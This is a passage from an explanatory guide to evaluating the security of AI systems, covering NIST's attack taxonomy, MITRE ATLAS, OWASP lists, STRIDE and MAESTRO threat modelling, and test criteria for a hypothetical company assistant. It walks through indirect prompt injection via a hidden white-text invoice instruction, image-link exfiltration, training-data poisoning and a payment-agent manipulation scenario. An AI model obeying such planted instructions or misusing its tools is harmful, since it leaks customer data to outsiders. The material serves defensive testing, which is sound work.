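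The 2025 edition gives little guidance on agents, however. Its section on their security takes up less than a page, compared with about eight pages for evasion attacks on predictive AI. A separate section of about four pages on indirect prompt injection covers some of the same material. But an evaluator of the company assistant, which can query a database and send mail, would find little help with those tools in particular.

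Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft drops the AI 100-2 numbering and refers to "SI systems" instead of "AI systems", but it keeps the 2025 edition's stated structure of learning methods, life-cycle stages and attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Comments may still change the text, so an evaluator who cites an attack by its NIST number should name the edition.

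### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE's catalogues describe the steps attackers take. ATT&CK, the older of the two, covers attacks on conventional computer systems. It is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, meaning an immediate goal of the attacker, and lists techniques for achieving that goal. For example, phishing is a technique under the tactic Initial Access. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques, such as phishing with an attachment. An attacker doesn't have to use every tactic or follow the order of the columns.

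Version 20 of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its matrix for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The matrix also records 178 groups of attackers and 57 campaigns, so readers can see who has used a technique. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations".

The new version adds techniques that involve AI, but an attacker who uses AI to write malware isn't attacking an AI system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used ATT&CK to study this kind of attacker. It examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found 482 different techniques. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.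 The number of techniques is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's skill, and a long list of techniques tried is likewise weak evidence of an evaluator's skill.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces it to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS in 2021. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK.

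The two without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from full knowledge of its internals to using a product that contains it. A stranger who emails the company assistant has the weakest kind of access, since the email reaches the model only through the product. AI Attack Staging covers preparations aimed at the model, such as training a substitute model or making the altered picture for an evasion attack. The attacker can do some of this work offline on their own computer, where the target's owner cannot detect it.

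The shared tactics also cover more in ATLAS. Persistence, or keeping access to a system, includes leaving poisoned training data behind. Lateral Movement, or moving from one part of a system to another, includes taking over AI agents, because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user.

MITRE updates ATT&CK and ATLAS separately, so the references between them can go out of date. In April 2026 it split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month. The July release of ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic that pointed to the old ATT&CK number. A test plan that uses both catalogues should record the version of each.

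### An ATLAS technique, field by field

ATLAS stores every technique as a short record. The technique AI Agent Tool Invocation is directly relevant to the company assistant.

| Field | Entry in the July 2026 release | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and name | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | Refer to the technique unambiguously in a test report |
| Description | The attacker uses access to an agent to call the tools connected to it | Derive tests |
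| Platforms | Agentic AI | Decide whether the technique applies to the system |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | Judge how much evidence supports the technique |
| Dates | Created 25 October 2023, modified 31 July 2026 | Check whether an older test plan needs revision |
| References | None | Look elsewhere for a worked attack |
| ATT&CK reference | None | Treat the technique as specific to AI |

The entry for Unsecured Credentials, by comparison, has an ATT&CK reference. It covers attackers who find passwords stored carelessly, for instance in a plain text file. Its platform is "Enterprise", and a conventional security tester would already know how to test for it.

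According to the description of AI Agent Tool Invocation, some agents have tools that their users can't reach directly, so an attacker can go through the agent to reach them. In the company, an employee with no login for the customer database could still get at it by asking the assistant. An agent can also start another application indirectly by opening a special kind of link, which may avoid the usual request for confirmation. An evaluator who has confirmed that the assistant asks before it sends an email should therefore also check whether a link can make another program send the message.

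The entry doesn't include a prompt to send, a number of attempts or a pass mark. To turn it into a test, the evaluator could list the assistant's tools, try to trigger each one from an account that isn't authorized to use it, and check the logs for calls that went through.

The maturity field shows how much evidence supports a technique. MITRE added it in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a realistic demonstration, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE rates jailbreaking, or getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, as Realized, and extracting a system prompt as only Feasible.

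An evaluator with little time might use this field to choose which techniques to test first, but the labels aren't always reliable. ATLAS rates phishing with deepfakes as Feasible, but Realized would fit better by MITRE's definition, because the same entry cites reports of real frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

### How case studies enter ATLAS

ATLAS also contains case studies, which show how techniques fit together in a single attack. The September 2025 update included one submitted by a user, and Cunningham (2026) reports that ATLAS has since gained more through collaboration with industry. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has helped set up a faster procedure for major incidents, called a Rapid Response Report.

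In an older case study, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, Microsoft's red team combined conventional and AI-specific steps to attack an internal service that used a machine-learning model. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Tactic | ATT&CK or ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The testers gather information about the model | Reconnaissance | Both |
| They enter the network with a valid account | Initial Access | ATT&CK |
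| They find the model file and training data | Collection | ATT&CK tactic, AI-specific target |
| They copy the files out of the network | Exfiltration | ATT&CK |
| They craft misleading inputs offline, using the copied model | AI Attack Staging | ATLAS only |
| They reach the running model through an exposed interface | AI Model Access | ATLAS only |
| They check that the inputs fool the running model | AI Attack Staging | ATLAS only |
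| They send the inputs again and achieve their goal | Impact | ATT&CK tactic, ATLAS technique |

By stealing the model file, the testers turned a black-box attack into a white-box one. They could search for misleading inputs on their own copy as many times as they liked, without querying the service until they were ready. Stricter access controls on the file would have made the attack much harder without any change to the model. An evaluator who tested only the model's robustness would have missed this defence. In a conventional penetration test, where testers try to break into a network, the evaluator might have stopped after stealing the files, without learning what an attacker could do with them.

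MITRE can also compare incidents to find the steps they share. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. These techniques are good candidates for early testing because a defence against one can block several attacks. However, MITRE identified them only from the incidents it examined, and attackers who are blocked may switch to other techniques.

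### How quickly ATLAS has grown

ATLAS has grown so quickly that counts of its contents should be read with their dates. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the figures for November 2025, and CyberDefenders gives those for May 2026.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
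| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | not given | not given |

EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. It doesn't name the release, but the number of techniques matches the May 2026 release if sub-techniques are included. Figures of 101 and 170 techniques may therefore refer to the same catalogue.

Much of the growth concerns agents. MITRE and the security company Zenity developed the agent techniques in the September 2025 release. The later project that CTID describes contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes a new release every month.

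This pace makes coverage percentages misleading. A test plan that covered half of the 66 techniques in September 2025 would have covered only a third of the techniques listed in May 2026, even with no change to the plan or the system under test. The total also includes techniques in which AI is the attacker's tool, such as generating deepfakes, and conventional ones, such as searching for stored passwords, so it is not a count of the ways to attack a model.

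### Cisco's criticism

ATLAS can only help evaluators find attacks that it contains. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) argues that the existing catalogues each cover only part of the field. Cisco, which sells network and security products, proposes its own catalogue of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. In the report's comparison of coverage, ATLAS gets "Yes" for AI security and "Partial" for life cycle and supply chain. It gets "No" both for systems with several agents or with tools and for multimodal systems, which handle images, sound or video as well as text.

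The criticism is plausible. A catalogue limited to documented attacks will lag behind the technology, because attackers must first exploit a new kind of system and someone must then report the attack, which victims often have reasons not to disclose. Chang and colleagues intend their catalogue to anticipate emerging risks as well, which should help evaluators assess new systems, such as a group of connected agents.

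But Cisco's "No" on tools is hard to defend. ATLAS has had an entry on AI Agent Tool Invocation since October 2023, two years before Cisco's report, and it included the agent techniques from Zenity by September 2025. Multimodal attacks had less coverage. The entry on hiding malicious instructions dates from March 2025. By July 2026 it covered instructions in image pixels and in data attached to audio files, but MITRE may have added that passage after Cisco's assessment. The criticism was probably fairest on communication between agents, where Cisco goes into detail on forged messages and agents that impersonate each other. Cisco also has an interest in the outcome, and its own framework is the only one to receive "Yes" in every row.

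ATLAS's demand for evidence also helps evaluators justify their tests. MITRE bases the catalogue on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. If a developer objects that nobody would attack the assistant in a certain way, the evaluator can cite a case in which someone did. An entry based on a theoretical possibility would leave them arguing about whether the test is worth running. Such evidence matters most when a failed test would delay a product.

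ATLAS also requires less evidence than the criticism suggests. A technique needs only to have worked in research to be rated Feasible, so ATLAS can list it before anyone has used it in a real attack. An evaluator could use ATLAS for the tests that a sceptical developer has to accept, then search Cisco's catalogue for attacks on newer features and mark any that have no documented case.

### OWASP's lists and the AI Exchange

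OWASP's best-known publication is a list of the ten most important security risks for web applications. OWASP has since produced similar lists for applications built on large language models and for those built on agents. The table gives the 2025 edition of the language-model list and the agent list published in December 2025.

| Rank | Language-model applications | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
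| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Supply chain | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Excessive agency | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | Insecure communication between agents |
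| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Misinformation | Exploitation of human trust in agents |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Rogue agents |

The entries in OWASP's list are of different kinds. Prompt injection is an attack, while sensitive information disclosure is a possible result of an attack. Excessive agency is a design weakness, where an application has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Misinformation doesn't require an attacker at all. Mixing them would be a fault in a taxonomy, but it does little harm in a list of what a development team should worry about first. For example, a company can reduce excessive agency by restricting an assistant's database rights before anyone knows which attacks would exploit them.

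OWASP's ranked lists are less suitable than ATLAS as a basis for tests. ATLAS links techniques to tactics, so an evaluator can assemble them into an attack and see where it could be stopped. The OWASP lists have no comparable structure, although their entries contain example scenarios and preventive measures. The rankings also reflect their compilers' judgement about applications in general. Unbounded consumption, in which an attacker runs up costs or exhausts the system's capacity, is last on the language-model list but could be the main concern of a company that pays for every query.

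The OWASP Top 10 lists only ten risks, and risks left off the list can still be important. A supplier who claims to have "covered the OWASP Top 10" has dealt with ten broad headings in some way, but a reader can't tell from this claim how many attacks the supplier tried under each heading or how many succeeded.

The OWASP AI Exchange is closer to a reference work, a continually updated online guide to threats to AI systems and the controls against them. It sorts threats by whether the attacker gets in through normal use of the model, during development, or through conventional attacks on the running system. An evaluator can start with one of the assistant's entry points, find the relevant threats, and see which controls to look for. The Exchange's contributors have also supplied material for ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft standard.

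### Indirect prompt injection in the three catalogues

Suppose a stranger sends the company an invoice with a hidden instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is for the assistant to look up all customers and email the list to an outside address.

NIST's taxonomy classifies the invoice as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). The index lists this class under availability, integrity and privacy, and the stolen customer list is a privacy violation. An evaluator could also test the other two goals, using one invoice that keeps the assistant busy with an endless task (availability) and another that makes it report the wrong bank details for a supplier (integrity).

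ATLAS breaks the same attack into steps, each of which gives the evaluator something to check:

- The stranger finds out which sources the assistant reads (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets). Has the company published this information?
- They write an instruction that gets past the assistant's defences (LLM Prompt Crafting). Does the assistant block known wordings?
- They hide the instruction in white text (LLM Prompt Obfuscation). Does the software remove invisible text before the model reads the invoice?
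- The assistant reads the invoice and follows the instruction (LLM Prompt Injection). How often does this happen in repeated attempts?
- The assistant queries the database and sends an email (AI Agent Tool Invocation). Do its permissions allow this, and does anybody have to confirm it?
- The customer list reaches the stranger (LLM Data Leakage). Does the mail system block or report the message?

The invoice is an example of prompt injection, the highest-ranked risk on OWASP's list for language models. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency also apply, because the customer list leaks and the assistant has more database access than it needs. The corresponding risks on OWASP's list for agents are agent goal hijack and tool misuse. These entries would help the evaluator persuade the company to deal with the problem soon, and they suggest narrower permissions as a remedy.

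| Catalogue | Unit of description | How the invoice appears | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Class of attack | One class, listed under three goals | Finding other kinds of harm to test |
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique within a tactic | A sequence of six techniques | Planning an attack and finding where to stop it |
| OWASP lists | Ranked risk | Three risks on one list and two on the other | Setting priorities and choosing preventive measures |

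These differences make the number of catalogue entries covered a poor measure of testing. This single invoice would count as one NIST class, six ATLAS techniques and five OWASP risks. A test report is easier to interpret if it states how many different invoices the evaluator sent, how often each succeeded, and which catalogue entries each was meant to test.

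## Threat modelling for systems that contain machine learning

The attack catalogues contain far more attacks than any one system faces. To choose among them, an evaluator writes a threat model, which describes what needs protection, who might attack it, and which entry points and attacks they might use. The evaluator does this before testing, because any attack left out of the threat model will probably go untested.

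### From a diagram to a ranked list

The analyst starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and organisations that exchange data with the system, the programs that process the data, the stores that hold it, and the flows between them. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that different people control or that have different rights. For example, a trust boundary separates every public web form from the program that receives its text, because anybody can type anything into the form and the program can write to a database.

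The next step is to list the assets and the likely attackers, with each attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Without these details, analysts can disagree about whether a threat is realistic, because an attack that is easy for an employee may be impossible for an outsider. The analyst then goes through the diagram, writes down what each attacker could do at each point, and ranks these attacks, usually by likelihood and harm.

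A mistake in the diagram carries over into every later step. If the analyst leaves out the nightly copy of a database to a backup server, nobody will consider the theft of the backup. Diagrams are also hard to draw, so *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the plan for an experiment on how well people check a list of threats, gives all participants the same finished diagram.

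### STRIDE, applied to a customer database

STRIDE is a widely used method for identifying threats systematically. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft, in 1999 according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. Its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat, each of which violates a different security property. The table applies them to the company's customer database before the company had an assistant, when sales staff logged in to it through a web page with a password.

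| Threat | Property it violates | At the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Somebody logs in with a salesperson's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody changes a customer's delivery address |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can plausibly deny what they did) | An employee exports the customer list, deletes the log entry and denies everything |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A fault in the web page shows salespeople one another's accounts |
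| Denial of service | Availability | A script sends so many searches that the database stops responding |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A salesperson finds a way to use the administrator's functions |

An analyst can apply STRIDE per element, taking each part of the diagram separately, or per interaction, taking each flow together with its sender and receiver. For example, an analyst working per element asks what could happen to the database, while one working per interaction asks separately about the searches that come from the web page and the copy that goes to the backup server.

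Either way, the work grows quickly, since six questions about each of 30 elements and flows make 180 questions. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, lists this growth among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good diagram and its lack of any ranking. *TRACE* also criticises the six categories for leaving out who acts and whether they had permission. That omission matters for the company assistant, which would send the customer list to a stranger from a valid account, using permissions the company gave it.

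### What to add for machine learning

A threat model for a system that contains machine learning should include assets that ordinary software lacks, such as training data and model weights. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE built around such assets. The analyst asks how each asset could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that property. Labelled training data, for example, need authenticity and integrity, so the analyst looks for spoofing and tampering. The assets also include validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training. An attacker who alters even one validation record may be able to make training stop too early.

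Mauri and Damiani also redefine the security properties. For confidentiality, let F be a model trained on a data set f, and let F′ be a model trained on the same data with one record, e, replaced by a random one. The data set f is confidential if, for every e, someone observing F in operation learns no more about e than someone observing F′. Membership inference exploits any difference between the two models.

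The worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at the stations sign each measurement, so the analyst can rule out an attacker who inserts fake measurements into the training data. But the energy company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures don't cover them. An attacker could still switch labels, such as by marking failing equipment as healthy. An analyst who treated "the training data" as a single signed asset might have missed this.

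This version of STRIDE-AI lists evasion and membership inference among the attacks on a model in use, but not prompt injection. A language model also needs its own trust boundary in the diagram, because it can't reliably keep instructions and data apart. A prudent rule is to treat all its output as if the least trustworthy author of its input had written it. A database query from the model then needs the same checks as text from a public web form.

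Retrieved text needs similar caution, even when it comes from the company's own shared drive, because employees may have saved documents there from outside sources, such as a supplier's price list.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE to generative AI and is separate from Mauri and Damiani's framework of the same name. It matches each of the six threats with one AI failure. Tampering becomes poisoning data or models, repudiation becomes losing the records that would trace an output to its source, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training. The matches are easy to remember but too narrow to use as a checklist. For instance, information disclosure becomes model inversion, which recovers training data, but the company's customer list would leak from a database that the model never trained on.

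### A threat model of the company assistant

Suppose the assistant's model runs on the outside developer's servers, while the surrounding software runs at the company. The data then flows as follows.

| Data flow | Trust boundary |
|---|---|
| A stranger's email reaches an employee's inbox | Between the public and the company |
| The employee sends the assistant's software a question | Between a user and a program with wider database rights than the user has |
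| The software fetches emails and shared documents | None on an ordinary diagram, but one belongs here because strangers wrote some of the text |
| The software sends the system prompt, question and fetched text to the model | Between the company and the outside developer |
| The model returns an answer or a request to use a tool | Around the model, whose output may follow a stranger's instruction |
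| The software queries the customer database | Between the assistant and data that most employees may not see in full |
| The software sends an email in the employee's name | Between the company and the public, if the recipient is outside |
| The company fine-tunes the model on old correspondence | Between text that anyone can send and data that shapes the model |

The main assets are the customer database, the employees' mail, the fine-tuning data, the weights, the system prompt and the ability to send mail in an employee's name. The next table lists six threats to these assets. Most of the catalogue numbers come from Kiribuchi and colleagues' 2025 mapping of attack classes to NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, so an evaluator should check them against the current releases.

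| Threat and STRIDE category | Attacker's goal | Access | Knowledge | Catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant send out the customer list (information disclosure, elevation of privilege) | A competitor wants the list | Can send an email | Guesses that an assistant reads the mail and can look up customers | NISTAML.015; AML.T0051, then AML.T0053 |
| An employee gets customer records through the assistant (elevation of privilege) | An employee without a database login wants a client's file | An ordinary employee account | Knows what the assistant can do | NISTAML.018; AML.T0053 |
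| Doctored emails enter the fine-tuning data (tampering) | A fraudster wants the assistant to give the wrong bank details for a supplier | Can send emails over several months | Guesses that the company trains the model on its mail | NISTAML.024; AML.T0020 |
| Somebody works out whether a complaint was in the fine-tuning data (information disclosure) | A competitor wants to confirm that a customer complained | A stolen employee account and many queries | Has the complaint's text and similar emails for training shadow models | NISTAML.033; AML.T0024.000 |
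| Enormous documents keep the assistant busy (denial of service) | An extortionist wants to stop the service or run up its costs | Can send an email | Needs only an address | NISTAML.014; AML.T0034 |
| An intruder changes the system prompt and deletes the logs (tampering, repudiation) | A thief wants lasting access that nobody notices | An administrator's password | Knows how the company hosts the software | ATT&CK, Valid Accounts |

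Writing down what access an attacker has sometimes rules out a threat. A competitor with a stolen employee account could search the mailbox for the complaint, and would have little reason to train shadow models for membership inference. That attack would matter more if the company let outsiders query the assistant, for example through a chat window on its website.

The analyst could rank the threats on the scale that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz propose, which multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, and 12 to 19 is high. For a chatbot similar to the company assistant, they gave prompt injection through emails a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, so the threat scored 20 and was critical. An analyst who put the likelihood at 3 would get 15 and rate the threat as high.

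The scale also gives questionable results for the assistant. Direct prompt injection is the scale's example of a likelihood of 5, and a leak of personal data has an impact of 5, so the curious employee scores 25 and ranks above the stranger with the email. But the likelihood scale measures how hard an attack is, not how many people can try it. Only the company's staff can question the assistant, whereas anyone can send it an email, so the stranger's email should probably rank first.

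### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

One email can be enough to steal the customer list because the assistant can read private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send information outside the company. The theft depends on all three features. If the assistant only summarised public news, it would read strangers' text but have nothing to leak. If it searched the database but never read outside text, a stranger would have no way to instruct it. If it did both but showed its answers only to the employee, a planted instruction might mislead the employee, but the list would not leave the company.

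EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved the same elements. According to the software vendor Augment Code, prompt injection could extract internal files without any action by the user, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Agents that browse the web are exposed in a similar way. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) includes the theft of login credentials among the attacks that can start from the content of a web page.

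The route by which data leaves the system is the easiest part to overlook. If an answer can include an image loaded from the web, the image's address can contain customer data, and the employee's browser will send that data to the attacker's server when it fetches the image. The analyst should therefore look for every way text can leave, including links and calendar invitations.

The company can use the software around the model to prevent the combination, for example by blocking mail to outside addresses once the assistant has read outside text in the same session. This wouldn't stop an email that makes the assistant overwrite a supplier's bank details, because that attack requires permission to change data but doesn't require sending any data outside the company.

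### MAESTRO and the evidence for AI-specific methods

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method for AI agents, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in February 2025. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
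5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. The agent ecosystem

The fifth layer would prompt someone analysing the company assistant to ask whether an attacker could tamper with the logs or the test results, which are easy to leave off a diagram. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for review in June, has ten layers.

Huang argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* adopts MAESTRO for almost the opposite reason. It argues that STRIDE-based methods have concentrated on poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples, while browsing agents also face other threats. Neither argument shows that STRIDE needs more categories. Poisoning is tampering with training data, and Mauri and Damiani had classified it that way in 2022. The better argument for MAESTRO is that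 a list of AI threats can help analysts who have never heard of the attacks that belong in STRIDE's categories.

Much of the published support for MAESTRO consists of worked examples. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies it to a network-monitoring agent and asserts that STRIDE doesn't cover an agent's reasoning and autonomous actions, but an analysis using only MAESTRO can't show what STRIDE would have missed. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a security firm's blog post, applies MAESTRO's layers to an agent that books flights. One threat it identifies is demand exceeding the available computing power, which an analyst using STRIDE would have found under denial of service.

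Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They tried 50 attack prompts three times each, and 80 per cent of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped markup from the emails and enclosed them in markers, 15 per cent succeeded. These figures must be rounded, because 30 attempts in a category can't produce the 75 per cent they report for indirect injection. The fixes evidently helped against these prompts. But prompt injection was already well known, and nobody analysed the same chatbot with plain STRIDE, so the test doesn't show that the framework finds more threats than STRIDE does.

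*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. It uses MAESTRO to analyse the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for AI agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf, and lists 48 threats. In one attack scenario, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant's catalogue includes a claim that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and a checking agent accepts this because a software update has loosened its instructions. The user sees no warning and approves the purchase, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid, so an analyst would find this attack only by following the merchant's text through several components to the payment.

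Aviv and colleagues tested how many of the 48 threats STRIDE would find by using STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model carries out the analysis. They ran it once on each of five versions of the payment system, and it produced 124 threat descriptions. A second language model compared these with the catalogue, and the researchers corrected one of its verdicts. STRIDE-GPT found 19 threats in full and 13 in part, and missed 16. It missed four of the seven threats to accountability, but only one of the nine in which an attacker misuses somebody else's authority. None of the descriptions added a threat to the catalogue.

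This is some evidence for MAESTRO, though weaker than it appears from the numbers. The researchers compiled the MAESTRO catalogue themselves but ran each version of the tool only once, and another run might have found different threats. They also checked the threats that the second model marked as matched, but not those it marked as missed. Two outside annotators confirmed that the 16 missed threats were real and distinct, but didn't check whether STRIDE-GPT had described any of them. Aviv and colleagues couldn't test *ASTRIDE* (2025), a STRIDE-based platform for agents, or a STRIDE-AI framework, because they found no public material for reproducing those analyses.

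### How much depends on the analyst

Experiments with human analysts give little reason to expect that changing the method alone will help much. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated a comparison of STRIDE per element and STRIDE per interaction because earlier results had been inconclusive. It measured productivity (how many threats a team finds in a given time) and precision (the share of reported threats that are correct). *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* summarises research on the two variants and reports that teams working per interaction did better, but that the difference in productivity and precision was not significant. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a replication of another comparison. The replication found the two methods equivalent in the quality of the threats and controls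 they produced, although the original study had not.

Counting threats can also mislead. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes an industrial case study in which one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but the researchers could confirm only 12 because the other 15 lacked a clear attack scenario or vulnerability. The eSTRIDE team documented 13, and all were correct. The STRIDE team found four threats marked H, presumably for high priority, and the eSTRIDE team found eight. Only one team used each method, so the better result may be due to the people rather than to eSTRIDE. The study still supports writing down each attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

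Ranking also depends on the analyst, especially when the scale is loosely defined. For the solar power system, Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, a companion to STRIDE in which the analyst scores each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and averages the scores. They use it only for quick assessments because its subjectivity can make results inconsistent. Tampering with the training data averaged 4.4 and tampering with the model 5.2. The two would have tied if the analyst had scored the discoverability of the data attack at 9 instead of 5.

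A detailed rubric seems to help people agree on how serious a threat is. Aviv and colleagues asked eight people from universities and industry to rate threats from their catalogue on 21 factors, from which the researchers calculated a severity band. Each person rated 15 threats, and 111 of the 120 resulting bands matched those of the original rater. Such agreement is easier to reach if most threats fall into the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for chance agreement, was 0.80 out of a maximum of 1, but with only 25 different threats the plausible range ran from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters were also given the threats, so the study shows that people can agree on a threat's severity once somebody has found it, but not that they would find the same threats.

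An evaluator can roughly estimate how many threats have been missed by having two analysts work separately and comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one analyst finds *a* threats, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. With 12 and 10 threats and 6 in common, the estimate is 20. The analysts have found 16 different threats between them, so about four are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all threats are equally easy to find, and analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same ones.

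## Mapping standards to attacks to write evaluation criteria

After writing the threat model, the evaluator can connect it to a standard with a mapping, a table that links each clause of the standard to the attacks the clause should stop. The evaluator can then turn each of these links into a criterion for judging the system. Other mappings link the clauses of one standard to those of another.

### From a clause to a criterion

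The evaluator takes one requirement and asks which techniques it should stop. The requirement in ETSI's standard that a system can withstand adversarial attacks should stop evasion and both kinds of prompt injection, among others. The evaluator drops any technique that is missing from the threat model and writes a separate criterion for each of the rest. A full criterion has eight fields:

- Asset: what the attacker wants to steal, change or disrupt
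- Attacker: the attacker's goal, access and knowledge
- Technique: the entry in an attack catalogue, with the edition
- Clause: the requirement that the system would breach
- Test: what the evaluator does
- Metric: what the evaluator counts
- Threshold: the worst result that still passes
- Evidence: what the evaluator keeps so that somebody else can check the result

The threat model supplies the first three fields and the standard supplies the fourth. The evaluator usually has to write the other four. The table fills in these fields for three of the assistant's threats. Its numbers are invented, and the thresholds are only placeholders because choosing them is a separate problem.

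| | Stolen customer list | Curious employee | Doctored training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question from the standard alone | Can the system withstand adversarial attacks? | Does the assistant have only the permissions its functions require? | Does the company's threat model address data poisoning? |
| Asset | Customer database | Customer database | Fine-tuning data, and through it the assistant's answers |
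| Attacker | A competitor who can send an email and guesses that the assistant can look up customers | An employee with an ordinary account and no database login | A fraudster who can send emails for months and guesses that the company trains on them |
| Technique | AML.T0051, then AML.T0053 | AML.T0053 | AML.T0020 |
| Clause | ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks | ETSI's provision on permissions | ETSI's provision on threat modelling |
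| Test | Send 50 invoices with hidden instructions, ten times each, to a copy of the assistant with a fake database | Ask for 30 customers' files from the employee's account, openly and by indirect routes such as summaries | Add 20 emails with false bank details to a copy of the correspondence, screen it as usual, fine-tune one model with what gets through and one without, and ask each for the details 100 times |
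| Metric | Attempts in which customer data leaves the company | Records that the database returns to the assistant | Extra wrong answers from the model trained on the doctored emails |
| Threshold | 0 of 500 | 0 | 1 of 100 |
| Evidence | Invoices, model version, system prompt, log of outgoing mail | Account rights, requests, log of database queries | Doctored emails, screening log, both models' answers |

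A company could answer the question about adversarial attacks by describing its email filter. The assistant meets the criterion only if it leaks no customer data in 500 attempts.

Stating what the attacker knows in the attacker field can prevent a later dispute. If an attack works only when the tester has read the system prompt, the company can fairly reply that a competitor wouldn't have it. If the criterion already includes that knowledge, the company has to object before the test instead of after failing it.

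In the criterion for the curious employee, the evaluator counts the records the database returns, not those that appear in the assistant's answer. This is because the assistant might fetch a record and decline to show it, but a differently worded request could still reveal it.

The criterion for doctored training data requires more than the clause it is mapped to, which covers only threat modelling. A company could analyse the attack carefully, fail the test and still conform to the clause. The evaluator should report such a failure as a security weakness, not as a breach of the clause. Otherwise the company would have good reason to contest the whole report.

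The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* advises recording the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context with every test result. It also notes that an update to the model, a prompt, a retrieval source or a tool can invalidate earlier evidence. The results for the assistant may therefore hold only until the outside developer next changes the model. When a company can't apply a control itself, the Exchange recommends requiring the supplier to apply it and checking the supplier's evidence. The company might have to do this for the poisoning criterion if the developer runs the fine-tuning.

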